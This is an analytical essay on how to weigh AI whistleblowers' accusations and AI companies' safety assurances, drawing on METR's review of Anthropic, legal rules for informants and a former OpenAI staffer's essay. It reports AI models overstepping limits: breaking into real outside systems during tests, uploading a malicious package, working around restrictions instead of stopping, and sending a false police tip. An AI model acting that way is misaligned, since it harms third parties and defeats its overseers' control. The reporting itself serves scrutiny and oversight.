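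### An engineer who misread what he saw

Blake Lemoine's case shows that an insider with excellent access can still be a poor guide. In June 2022 Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told The Washington Post that the company's unreleased chatbot system, LaMDA, was sentient, meaning it had feelings and experiences. He had been testing whether it produced discriminatory language, and had talked with it at length. Google replied that its ethicists and engineers had reviewed his concerns and that the evidence did not support them. It suspended him for breaching confidentiality and dismissed him in July.

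Lemoine seems to have been sincere, and he risked his job to speak. He also published an edited transcript, so outsiders could read much of the evidence he relied on. In the transcript, LaMDA wrote fluently about loneliness, joy and fear of being switched off. But Lemoine had told the system that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and then asked if that was true. Engineers train such systems on huge amounts of human writing, in which people constantly describe their feelings, so LaMDA would probably have continued the conversation in the same way whether or not it felt anything. The transcript was therefore almost no evidence of sentience, and more hours of similar conversation would not have strengthened it.

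Researchers have no agreed test for sentience in a machine, so nobody has proved Lemoine's conclusion false, but his reasoning still failed. Once the transcript was public, he had little relevant evidence that outsiders lacked, and experts who had never used LaMDA could judge the inference as well as he could. Likewise, when insiders publish a test result that alarmed them, readers can trust their account of the result and still get a second opinion on what it means.

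### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's collection

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has assembled the largest set of such cases among the sources here. Its *Case Studies* presents six named and 16 anonymous cases, chosen from more than 70 the group had identified. The named cases involve Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn letter, Frances Haugen at Facebook, Timnit Gebru and Jack Poulson at Google, Lukasz Krupski at Tesla, and Shane Jones at Microsoft. Several concern products other than frontier models, such as social media and driver-assistance software.

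AIWI worked from public sources such as news articles and records of congressional hearings. It asked the whistleblowers to review the case studies and endorse the final versions, though not all of them replied. It did not ask any of the companies for their side, and says so. As a result, some summaries, such as the one about OpenAI's testing time, leave out the accused company's response. AIWI sometimes included denials that were already in the news, such as a US government agency's rejection of a report that officials were using Grok to monitor the agency's employees.

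The group writes that 100% of the named cases "resulted in company impact". Its definition of impact includes greater public or regulatory scrutiny, which a false accusation can produce. The collection would also have been less likely to include accusations that nobody noticed. More concrete outcomes are better evidence. For example, Tesla recalled two million vehicles after Krupski raised concerns about its driver-assistance feature, although regulators may have had other reasons to want a recall.

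The collection also has small counting errors. Its overview attributes six anonymous cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, but its list contains seven and six. It is useful as an index to the original reporting, which a reader would need to check before relying on a particular claim.

### The cases by kind of claim

In the table, a claim is "confirmed" if the company admitted it or a genuine document shows it. It is "partly confirmed" if documents, sworn testimony or several people support it but an important element is unresolved. It is "disputed" if the two sides contradict each other or are in court, and no public record shows who is right. It is "uncheckable" if no existing record could settle it.

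| Claim | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements tied equity to silence | Document | Confirmed |
| Meta's rules let chatbots engage children romantically | Document | Confirmed |
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 | Event | Confirmed |
| The joint safety board had not approved that test | Event | Partly confirmed |
| Altman wrongly said that lawyers had cleared a model to skip review | Event | Partly confirmed |
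| The Superalignment team never got the computing power OpenAI promised | Event | Partly confirmed |
| OpenAI cut safety testing from months to days | Event | Partly confirmed |
| OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to 16 | Event | Partly confirmed |
| xAI had two or three safety staff for most of 2025 | Event | Partly confirmed |
| AI teams believe AI could kill everyone by 2030 | Others' beliefs | Partly confirmed |
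| OpenAI tested GPT-4o too hastily | Judgement | Disputed |
| Safety at OpenAI took "a backseat to shiny products" (Leike) | Judgement | Disputed |
| xAI dismissed Kim because of his warnings | Motive | Disputed |
| Advanced AI has a 70% chance of causing catastrophe | Forecast | Uncheckable |
| LaMDA was sentient | Interpretation | Uncheckable, with weak evidence |

Both claims about documents were confirmed soon after a reporter obtained the text. Claims about events took longer to confirm, and the confirmation usually remains incomplete because the companies hold the decisive logs, budgets and staff lists. Leaked documents are unlikely to settle whether Leike's verdict on OpenAI's culture is right, although his remark about computing power gave reporters something specific to check.

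### Why these cases give no accuracy rate

None of the table's claims about events has proved plainly false. But outsiders are more likely to learn how a claim turned out when the critic was right, so this record doesn't show that insiders who report events at AI developers are nearly always right.

Suppose that insiders make 100 specific accusations and 60 are true. One leaked contract or email can prove an accusation, so suppose that proof emerges for one in five of the true ones. To refute a false accusation, a company may have to open complete records, which even an innocent company may be unwilling to do, so suppose that only one in 20 of the false ones is refuted. The public would then see 12 confirmations and two refutations, and the accusations would appear 86% accurate. If only 30 of the 100 were true, they would still appear 63% accurate.

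Press coverage also skews which cases appear here. Reporters return to a story when a company reverses its denial, as Microsoft did, but few write about an anonymous complaint that led nowhere. This section includes only claims that can be compared with later evidence, which excludes those no one followed up.

The number of successes also depends on how one counts claims. Kokotajlo's account of the India test is one success if counted as a single claim. If the model and the approval are counted separately, it contains one confirmed claim and one partly confirmed claim, and his statement that the board did nothing afterwards would be a third claim. Coxon's single sentence could likewise count as a forecast, a report of beliefs or both.

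Many of the cases also involve the same company and the same few people. Hilton and Kokotajlo both spoke about the exit agreements and the India test, and Kokotajlo also spoke about the shrinking safety staff. In 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, gathered such accounts into "The OpenAI Files". As Nolan points out, much of the material had already appeared in the press. The compilation makes the criticism easier to find, but it should not make someone who has read the original articles more confident that the criticism is right.

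The starting estimate of 45% to 70% from hotline data therefore remains the better guide to a named former employee's specific claim about an event. Kokotajlo was right about India, which is some reason to listen closely to his next statement about what happened inside a company. It is much weaker evidence about someone else who resigns from another developer, and it has almost no bearing on Kokotajlo's forecast of catastrophe.

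## How companies' and employees' assurances about safety have held up

Assurances about safety come from executives, press officers, safety reports and ordinary staff, and should be judged by the same standard as accusations. Microsoft denied that it had tested GPT-4 in India but later confirmed that it had. False assurances like this are easier to find than true ones, because when a company truthfully says it finished its tests, leaks and follow-up reporting are unlikely to confirm it. The known cases therefore make companies look less truthful, and critics more accurate, than they are.

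### What people gain by reassuring the public, and what they can see

The most obvious interest behind these assurances is the value of the company's shares, especially when it is about to go public. Anthropic began the process of selling shares to the public when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Companies also have sales to protect. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), so losing even 1% of it to customers' doubts would cost $170 million a quarter. Staff who praise the company please the people who decide on promotions, and a head of testing who calls the tests adequate is judging her own work. Good publicity may also help a company argue that it doesn't need regulating.

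But current employees usually have the best access. A former employee's direct knowledge ends when she leaves, and a developer can change its testing within weeks. Current employees also work with models that the public can't try. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had two successors to its Claude Mythos 5 model and was using the more capable one heavily inside the company (SC Media, *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*, 2026). Anyone who dismissed current employees because they own company shares would be ignoring the people who knew most about that model.

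### Two studies of what companies publish

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Nine more signed later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

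The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy. They averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work and not published it, since only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A careful company also has the most reason to stay silent about security, and some of the signatories barely develop models at all. The 17% is therefore weak evidence that companies guard their weights badly.

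High scores are limited evidence too, because Wang and colleagues left out leaks and press reports, so each company controlled its own score. For example, OpenAI's result on whether it advanced AI safety research could not reflect what its staff had told reporters about the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 developers, which set out what the companies promise to do. The 65 weighted criteria covered how a developer identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it divides responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

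The scoring criteria partly explain these low marks. They adapt practices that industries such as aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop. They also follow an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, worked on this study, so a developer with a different but sensible approach could lose marks. Scoring the frameworks also took a good deal of judgement.

The finding about wording depends less on the standard used to judge the companies. Most of them wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". A company that uses such wording can truthfully say it complied whether or not it paused, so its statement is almost no evidence of whether it did. Some companies also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification, so a claim of compliance may refer to an easier standard than it did a year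 earlier.

Both studies measure what developers disclose, not what they do, so a developer's scores don't establish whether it tests its models carefully or cuts the tests short.

### Anthropic's August report and METR's inspection

To find out whether an assurance is true, someone has to check it against the company's records. METR did this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, looking at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. That speed matters for safety because, if models help build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than staff can test for them.

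*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework for AI speeding up AI development. The company meets it if its models improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the difference. Meeting it commits Anthropic to plans such as recording critical development work and searching the records for security threats.

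Anthropic said in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that AI had sped up its research considerably but had "not yet" doubled the pace. METR could also read a private version, and Brinsa (2026) describes the difference in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the same document that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

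The public sentence was as consistent with an acceleration of 1.3 as with 1.97, so readers could not tell that Anthropic thought the acceleration might already have passed 2. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not. The August assurance was therefore probably true, but it misled readers about how uncertain it was.

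METR's wider inquiry ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free model access, mainly for data analysis. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic for those models' scores.

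METR's main measurement used an index that combines many benchmarks. On this index, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. From all its evidence, METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of about 2, and said that 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase.

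In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff gave a very different figure, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They had direct access to the model and no obvious reason to lie to each other. But an engineer who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may fail. So even a sincere and accurate account of an employee's own work can be a poor guide to how fast the company is moving.

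Outsiders can check only part of METR's conclusion. A LessWrong forum user, dprkay (2026), replotted the published scores in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that they also fitted a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace. More data might settle which reading is right, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it had cut confidential details that might help competitors speed up their own work. This is plausible, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason.

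METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Relying on METR's judgement is still better than relying on Anthropic's alone. METR needs developers' cooperation to do such work, which gives it some reason to soften its criticism, but it published a finding that Anthropic's report had understated the problem.

METR had found weaknesses in Anthropic's assurances before. In May, METR (2026) wrote of the company's February risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR still accepted the conclusion because of later evidence. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* reports that David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and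 found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic employees could have sincerely believed those systems were sound before then.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic changed its account between two SEC filings. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 2 November, it added that this had already happened. METR published its findings three days later. Anthropic probably knew by then what they would be, because it had the right to redact the text.

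In a second amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said it met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for its new Mythos 5.2 model that it did not think the model met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the framework counts a doubling Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. For the same reason, the November amendment does not prove the August report false.

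Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom, and noted that the company did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in a share offering, so a filing deserves more weight than a press statement. The risk of a lawsuit may also explain why the franker statement appeared in the filing.

Google gave a simpler assurance in its model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which lists the company's comparable thresholds as "not reached", according to the forecasting site FutureSearch. That entry alone doesn't show how far the model was from the thresholds, which was the important part in Anthropic's case.

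### Admissions that damage the company

A statement against interest, meaning one that harms the speaker if people believe it, deserves extra weight because few people would make it if it were false. Speakers may stay silent about many damaging facts, but false confessions are so rare that a confession is still very strong evidence.

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

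On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

There is little reason to doubt that these events happened. But Anthropic also wrote that it had found no attempt at concealment in the four break-ins and that the actions had minimal impact on websites. These assurances serve the company's interest, so they need separate evidence even though they appear alongside an admission.

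Admissions can also show that an earlier assurance was too favourable. In the August risk report, Anthropic cited the recent incidents and raised its rating for hazards such as models tampering with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also disclosed that filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic therefore downgraded a verdict it had given in February. Outsiders would have found it very hard to discover the missing filters, so this admission is particularly good evidence of candour.

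A company loses less by admitting facts that are likely to come out anyway. Victims of a break-in, for example, may find traces of it in their own logs. The October disclosure included the case of a false tip about unsolved murders that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent to a Philadelphia police website in July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

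Companies also choose what to admit. The four break-ins did not include a separate incident that UK government testers reported. Ranking developers by their number of admissions would penalise those that looked hardest for problems and published what they found. A company may also admit small faults so that readers will trust it about large ones, but its honesty about a police tip is little evidence that its tests for biological weapons are adequate.

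Critics can make statements against interest too. Daniel Kokotajlo weakened his own case when he acknowledged that the central point of his story about Microsoft's test in India was hearsay. His admission was a reason to think he was accurately repeating what others had told him.

### Warnings as marketing

Some apparent admissions may help the company, because a developer that calls its model dangerous also tells customers that the model is powerful. Businesses pay for coding and cybersecurity abilities, for example. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after tests found significant progress in both, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

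A warning can also make a company look responsible. Zimmermann's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (2026) quotes Anthropic's remark that no company had publicly shared evidence of such misuse. Even faster research can be a selling point. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the business plan Anthropic presented to investors as centered on AI that improves itself. Investors who believe in that plan may see crossing the threshold as good news.

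These interests make a warning weaker evidence of danger. Suppose a developer would have an 80% chance of calling its model dangerous if it were and a 40% chance if it were not, because the publicity is useful either way. The warning would then raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous only from 20% to 33%. A confession that was 100 times as likely if true as if false would raise the same estimate to 96%.

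But marketing doesn't explain some of Anthropic's conduct well. A company eager to advertise faster research could have rounded 1.97 up to 2 in August, but Anthropic told the public "not yet". It put its later determination in an amended filing and apparently did little to publicise it. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had played down the danger in the original filing and tried to sound like a normal company. Missing filters and a misconfigured test suggest carelessness, which is unlikely to attract customers.

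A warning that helps a company's marketing can still be true. METR, which had no model to sell, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who described the inquiry as her colleagues' work, said that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

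A company's actions after a warning are often better evidence than the warning itself, because delays cost money. X-Risk Daily reported that OpenAI said on 18 August it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Comparing OpenAI's training schedules from before and after that date would show whether it did.

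## Criteria for judging a claim

Outsiders usually have to assess an accusation or an assurance before any leak or inspection settles it. Judges and intelligence analysts also often have to act on statements from people they can't question, and they have developed rules for doing so.

### Police informants

To get a search warrant, American police must show a judge probable cause, a fair probability that the search will find evidence of a crime. Their evidence is often a tip from an informant whom the judge never meets. In *Aguilar v. Texas* (1964), police had sworn only that a credible person had given them reliable information about drugs in a house. The Supreme Court ruled that the judge also needed to know how the informant had learned of the drugs and why the police thought he was telling the truth.

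The Court applied this two-part test in *Spinelli v. United States* (1969). An informant had told the FBI that William Spinelli was taking illegal bets on two telephones, and agents had followed Spinelli to a flat that had phones with those numbers. The Court still found the tip inadequate because nobody had explained how the informant knew about the betting, and he could have heard that much in a bar. A newspaper story that relies on "a person familiar with the matter" has the same defect, because readers can't tell whether that person ran the tests or heard about them from someone else.

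The Court relaxed the test in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). Police near Chicago had received an anonymous letter saying that Lance and Sue Gates sold drugs. It predicted that Sue would drive their car to Florida and that Lance would fly down a few days later and bring it back full of drugs. Officers confirmed that Lance flew to Florida and drove north the next morning with a woman. When the couple got home, police searched the car and found about 350 pounds of marijuana.

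The letter failed both parts of the old test, since nobody knew who had written it or how the writer had learned the information in it. The Court upheld the warrant anyway and told judges to consider the "totality of the circumstances". Strong evidence that an informant is truthful can now make up for weak evidence of how the informant knows, or the reverse, and police work that confirms the story can make up for weakness in either.

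Taken literally, this goes too far, because an honest person can still be guessing. Justice Byron White had written in *Spinelli* that an informant's good record could not by itself justify believing his latest report. The confirmed predictions are a better reason for trusting the letter in *Gates*. Few people outside the couple's circle would have known their travel plans in advance, so getting them mostly right was evidence of access, although the writer wrongly predicted that Sue would fly home. Several states, including New York and Washington, kept the two-part test under their own constitutions.

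Accurate details make a claim more credible only if they are hard for outsiders to learn. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Police found him and the gun, but the Supreme Court held that the search was unlawful. Anyone passing the bus stop could have described the shirt, so the description did not show that the caller knew about the gun. Similarly, correctly naming a developer's managers adds little credibility to an anonymous post's claim that the company skipped a test.

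### Unnamed former employees in shareholder suits

Judges in securities cases, like newspaper readers, often have to weigh insiders' claims. Under a 1995 law, shareholders who accuse a company of fraud must set out specific facts that strongly suggest an intent to deceive, generally before they can demand the company's documents. Their lawyers therefore rely heavily on former employees, many of them unnamed.

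In *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000), shareholders said that the clothing retailer AnnTaylor had hidden how much of its inventory was old and nearly worthless. A federal appeals court in New York ruled that the shareholders' lawyers did not have to name their sources if they described them in enough detail to make it probable that a person in that job would have the information. The court worried that requiring names would deter informants and expose them to retaliation.

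The federal appeals court in Chicago was much harsher in *Higginbotham v. Baxter* (2007), a case that relied on five confidential witnesses. The Supreme Court had just told judges to compare the evidence of fraud with innocent explanations, and the Chicago judges doubted that they could do this when the witnesses were unnamed. "Perhaps they are lying. Perhaps they don't even exist," they wrote. They thought courts should usually give anonymous witnesses' claims much less weight.

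Half a year later the same court accepted unnamed sources in a case against Tellabs, a maker of telecommunications equipment. The complaint cited more than two dozen. They gave convincing detail, some confirmed what others said, and their job descriptions suggested they had seen the relevant facts firsthand. The court would have preferred names but let the suit continue. The two rulings are compatible if the discount depends on how much else the judge knows about the source.

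A good description of a source can also be wrong, as *City of Livonia v. Boeing* (2013) shows. Boeing's 787 airliner failed wing tests in 2009, and shareholders claimed that executives already knew this when they said the plane would fly on schedule. The complaint cited an unnamed Boeing engineer who supposedly had direct access to the test files. When questioned, he denied almost everything the shareholders' investigator had attributed to him, and he turned out to have worked for a contractor. None of the shareholders' lawyers had spoken to him before filing the complaint.

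As described, this source would have satisfied *Novak*. But a description of a source is itself testimony, and this one came from lawyers who got it from an investigator. Readers of a news story likewise depend on the reporter's description, so it matters whether the reporter spoke to the source directly and confirmed the person's job.

### Grades for sources and reports

Military intelligence services in NATO countries rate a source and its information separately, because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular piece of information is true. Analysts grade the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) and the information from 1 (confirmed) to 5 (improbable). If they can't judge, they use F for the source or 6 for the information.

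Analysts apply the grades inconsistently, a problem Daniel Irwin and David Mandel reviewed in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (2019). The scales don't define how often a "usually reliable" source is right, and research has found that military personnel attach quite different probabilities to the same grade. Raters also tend to match the two grades, giving a B source a 2, which defeats the purpose of rating the source and the information separately. The letter grade also combines honesty, expertise and past record, although a source may be excellent on one subject and ignorant of another.

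Irwin and Mandel argued that such scales mask subjective judgement instead of guiding it. They recommended that analysts estimate a numerical probability that the information is accurate, and revise it as more information comes in. The grade F is still useful for outsiders, because it separates a source they can't assess from one they have reason to distrust. An unsigned post by someone who claims to work at a developer is a source they can't assess.

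### Nine questions, in order

These tests and the outcomes of past claims suggest the following questions for an accusation or a reassurance:

1. What kind of claim is it?
2. How does the speaker know?
3. Is it specific enough to check?
4. Is there a document?
5. Does anyone confirm it independently?
6. Is the speaker competent to interpret what they saw?
7. What does the speaker gain or lose by saying it?
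8. What exactly does the other side deny?
9. What would show that the claim is false?

The first criterion is the kind of claim, because it determines how much the other criteria can settle. Companies substantiated a much larger share of hotline reports about misuse of assets than of reports about retaliation, where the dispute is usually over motive. Among the claims about AI developers, the two about documents proved correct, while no record could settle the forecasts. A statement that mixes several kinds of claim has to be split up before anyone can assess it.

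The next criterion is access, because even an honest and intelligent speaker who lacks it has no first-hand knowledge to report. Access was half of the *Aguilar* test, and the decision in *Novak* depended on it. Hearsay can still be right, as Daniel Kokotajlo's account of Microsoft's test in India was on the main point, but the outsider then has to judge whether someone they can't identify had access.

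Specific claims give other people something to contradict. In *Gates*, the Court said that an explicit, detailed account of something the informant saw firsthand deserves extra weight even if his motives are doubtful. By contrast, when Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's safeguards research team in February 2026, his letter warned that "the world is in peril". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not say why he was leaving. The letter is some evidence of how he felt but almost none of what Anthropic did. Specificity ranks below access because people can invent details.

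A genuine document can settle a claim about its own contents almost immediately, as OpenAI's exit agreements did. The speaker's access, motives and character then don't matter on that point. Documents rank fourth only because an outsider must know what the claim is before judging whether a document proves it. For example, a contract shows its terms but not who knew about them.

Independent confirmation is nearly as powerful as documents. In the worked example, a second independent report raised the estimate far more than a repetition of the first did. Confirmation ranks below documents because outsiders can rarely establish that reports are independent. For example, they often can't tell whether anonymous sources in two newspapers are different people.

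Competence ranks sixth for claims about simple events, because reporting them takes little expertise. For judgements and forecasts it ranks third, after access, because a speaker with excellent access can still misread the evidence, as Blake Lemoine did at Google.

The evidence supports ranking an insider's interests below some other criteria, although many people ask about them first. In the laboratory, self-interest made reports much less reliable only when false reports were rewarded as much as true ones, and a grudge justified only slightly less trust. What an insider loses or risks by speaking belongs under the same question, because it also bears on sincerity and not on honest mistakes.

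A company's denial ranks eighth because companies deny true and false accusations alike. Outsiders should compare the denial's wording with the accusation, since a company that answers "you skipped the test" with "safety is our priority" has not denied anything. Even a precise denial can turn out to be wrong, as Microsoft's did. A denial is much stronger if the company backs it with a record that someone outside the company has examined. If the original claim is a company's reassurance, outsiders should judge the critic's rebuttal in the same way.

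The last question, what evidence would count against the claim, tests the outsider as well as the speaker. Someone who believes that a company cut its tests short should be able to name a record that would change their mind, such as a log showing three weeks of work. If no record would, the belief no longer depends on evidence. This question comes last because its answer depends on how the earlier ones have narrowed the claim.

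### Manner, seniority and signatures

An insider's manner is a poor guide to whether a claim is true, because people detect lies only slightly better than chance. Outsiders should barely change their estimate of a claim based on how confident or hesitant the insider sounds in an interview.

An insider's position matters to the extent that it indicates access or competence, and outsiders can ask about those directly. A chief executive may know less about last week's tests than a junior engineer who ran them. An impressive title may also be inaccurate, as the source's was in the Boeing case.

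The number of signatures on a letter shows how many people support it, but seldom how many have first-hand knowledge of its claims. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless the board brought back Sam Altman. Platformer pointed out that, given the company's commercial prospects, their equity would be worth millions of dollars. Their signatures were strong evidence that they wanted him back, but weak evidence about whether he had been candid with the board. The same caution applies to the petitions to slow AI development that hundreds of employees signed in 2026. Signatories also see who else has signed, so their decisions are not independent. A letter from five people who each describe a test they ran would be better evidence than a letter from 500 people who share a concern.

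### David Robinson's essay

Robinson's essay, published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, is almost entirely about OpenAI, where he had worked for three and a half years. According to 爱范儿, he led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes him as a conduit between the technical teams and the public, and notes that he is neither a programmer nor a data scientist. He therefore saw firsthand how OpenAI prepared for a launch, but he probably relied on the people who ran the tests for many of the results.

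The essay contains several kinds of claim, and the table separates them.

| Robinson's claim | Kind | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Event | OpenAI disclosed it |
| He never met a colleague with experience in aviation, nuclear or financial safety | Event | His own experience |
| Staff were too busy with launches to consider big changes | Event, loosely worded | His own experience, and other accounts of haste |
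| Trial and error guarantees periodic failures | Argument | Reasoning that anyone can assess |
| The industry's measures of how well AI matches human values are coarse | Technical judgement | Published tests that outside experts can assess |
| The company's culture is broken | Judgement | The events above, and his choice of standard |
| Smarter models will make the situation more dangerous | Forecast | Reasoning, but no existing record |

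The claim about Hugging Face is the best supported and depends least on Robinson's word. *OpenAI总裁*, 卜's Chinese summary of an interview with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reports that he conceded the test environment had flaws. But outsiders already knew about the break-in, so they should not treat an insider's mention of it as new evidence.

Robinson's claim about his colleagues adds new information. He is the best authority on whom he met, and the claim is specific enough to embarrass him if former colleagues remember otherwise. An outsider could reasonably put its probability above the 45% to 70% that suits a named person's specific claim about an event. However, the claim would still be true if OpenAI employed a former reactor engineer he never met.

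The remark about busy staff is vaguer. It is consistent with earlier reports that OpenAI shortened its tests, but those reports relied on anonymous sources, so outsiders can't be sure how independent the accounts are. Launch schedules and the minutes of planning meetings would help show whether staff ever discussed major changes. Robinson would also be an excellent witness on whether any of the 12 safety reports left out something important, though the passages that news outlets have quoted contain no such accusation.

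Whether the culture is "broken" depends mostly on the standard. Robinson wants developers to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human error can't cause a disaster. A monitoring system that raises an alarm without stopping the model, as OpenAI's did, is a serious failure by that standard, but a fault that someone noticed by the standard of ordinary software companies, which release products and fix them later. He argues for the stricter standard on the grounds that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that these grow as systems become more capable. Readers can judge this argument without trusting him. One reply is that aviation also learned much from accidents, although regulators now demand extensive evidence before a new aircraft carries passengers.

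The former OpenAI staffer was careful about whom he blamed. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling his former colleagues smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices". Someone who only wanted revenge would be less likely to say this, so it slightly supports his sincerity.

OpenAI's reply did not contest the facts. Bot Mutiny quotes the spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the company was making "significant changes to strengthen security", working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring so that it could respond to worrying behaviour earlier in training. He did not mention the staffing claim, which OpenAI could easily have weakened by naming an employee with a background in aviation or nuclear safety. This omission is only mild evidence for Robinson, because a press office may prefer to talk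 about improvements.

Pusateri's statement that OpenAI pauses training or holds back models when it needs to has better support. Besides cancelling Astra 6.1, the company had stopped training its most advanced models and notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). These steps cost money and are evidence that the company sometimes puts care before speed. But several of them followed the summer's break-ins, which fits Robinson's description of a company that reacts after failures. An outsider can accept both Robinson's account of how OpenAI works and the company's account of what it has recently stopped.

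Robinson's character and motives add little to the evidence for or against his claims. Matias (2026), who knows him, called him one of the "most principled" people he knew, which is a reason to think Robinson is sincere but not evidence about OpenAI's staffing. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm and wrote, "The decision to speak out is mine alone." The firm may have improved the essay's style and reach, as OpenAI's press office does for the company's statements, so readers should give even less weight than usual to how persuasive either sounds.

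His change of mind is more informative. Talking Points Memo reports that he joined OpenAI sceptical of both the enthusiasts and the prophets of doom, and came to think he couldn't rule out catastrophe. He is therefore less likely to have arrived looking for evidence of danger. The same article raises the possibility that he had absorbed his colleagues' assumptions after three years, in which case his new opinion doesn't independently confirm theirs.

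### Should critics disclose their shares?

Some of Robinson's readers demand that departing critics disclose their shareholdings. This demand has some merit, because money can affect what people say and readers can't allow for an interest they don't know about.

A speaker's shareholding is hard to interpret. If Robinson still held OpenAI shares, his criticism of the company would suggest he was sincere, and if he had sold them, that would give him no reason to lie. But critics could hold either against him. 爱范儿 reports that some commenters thought the essay was covert marketing for OpenAI's share sale, since frightening descriptions make AI seem powerful, while others mocked people who speak up only after getting rich. If a listener would distrust the speaker either way, knowing whether he holds shares gives that listener no evidence of his sincerity.

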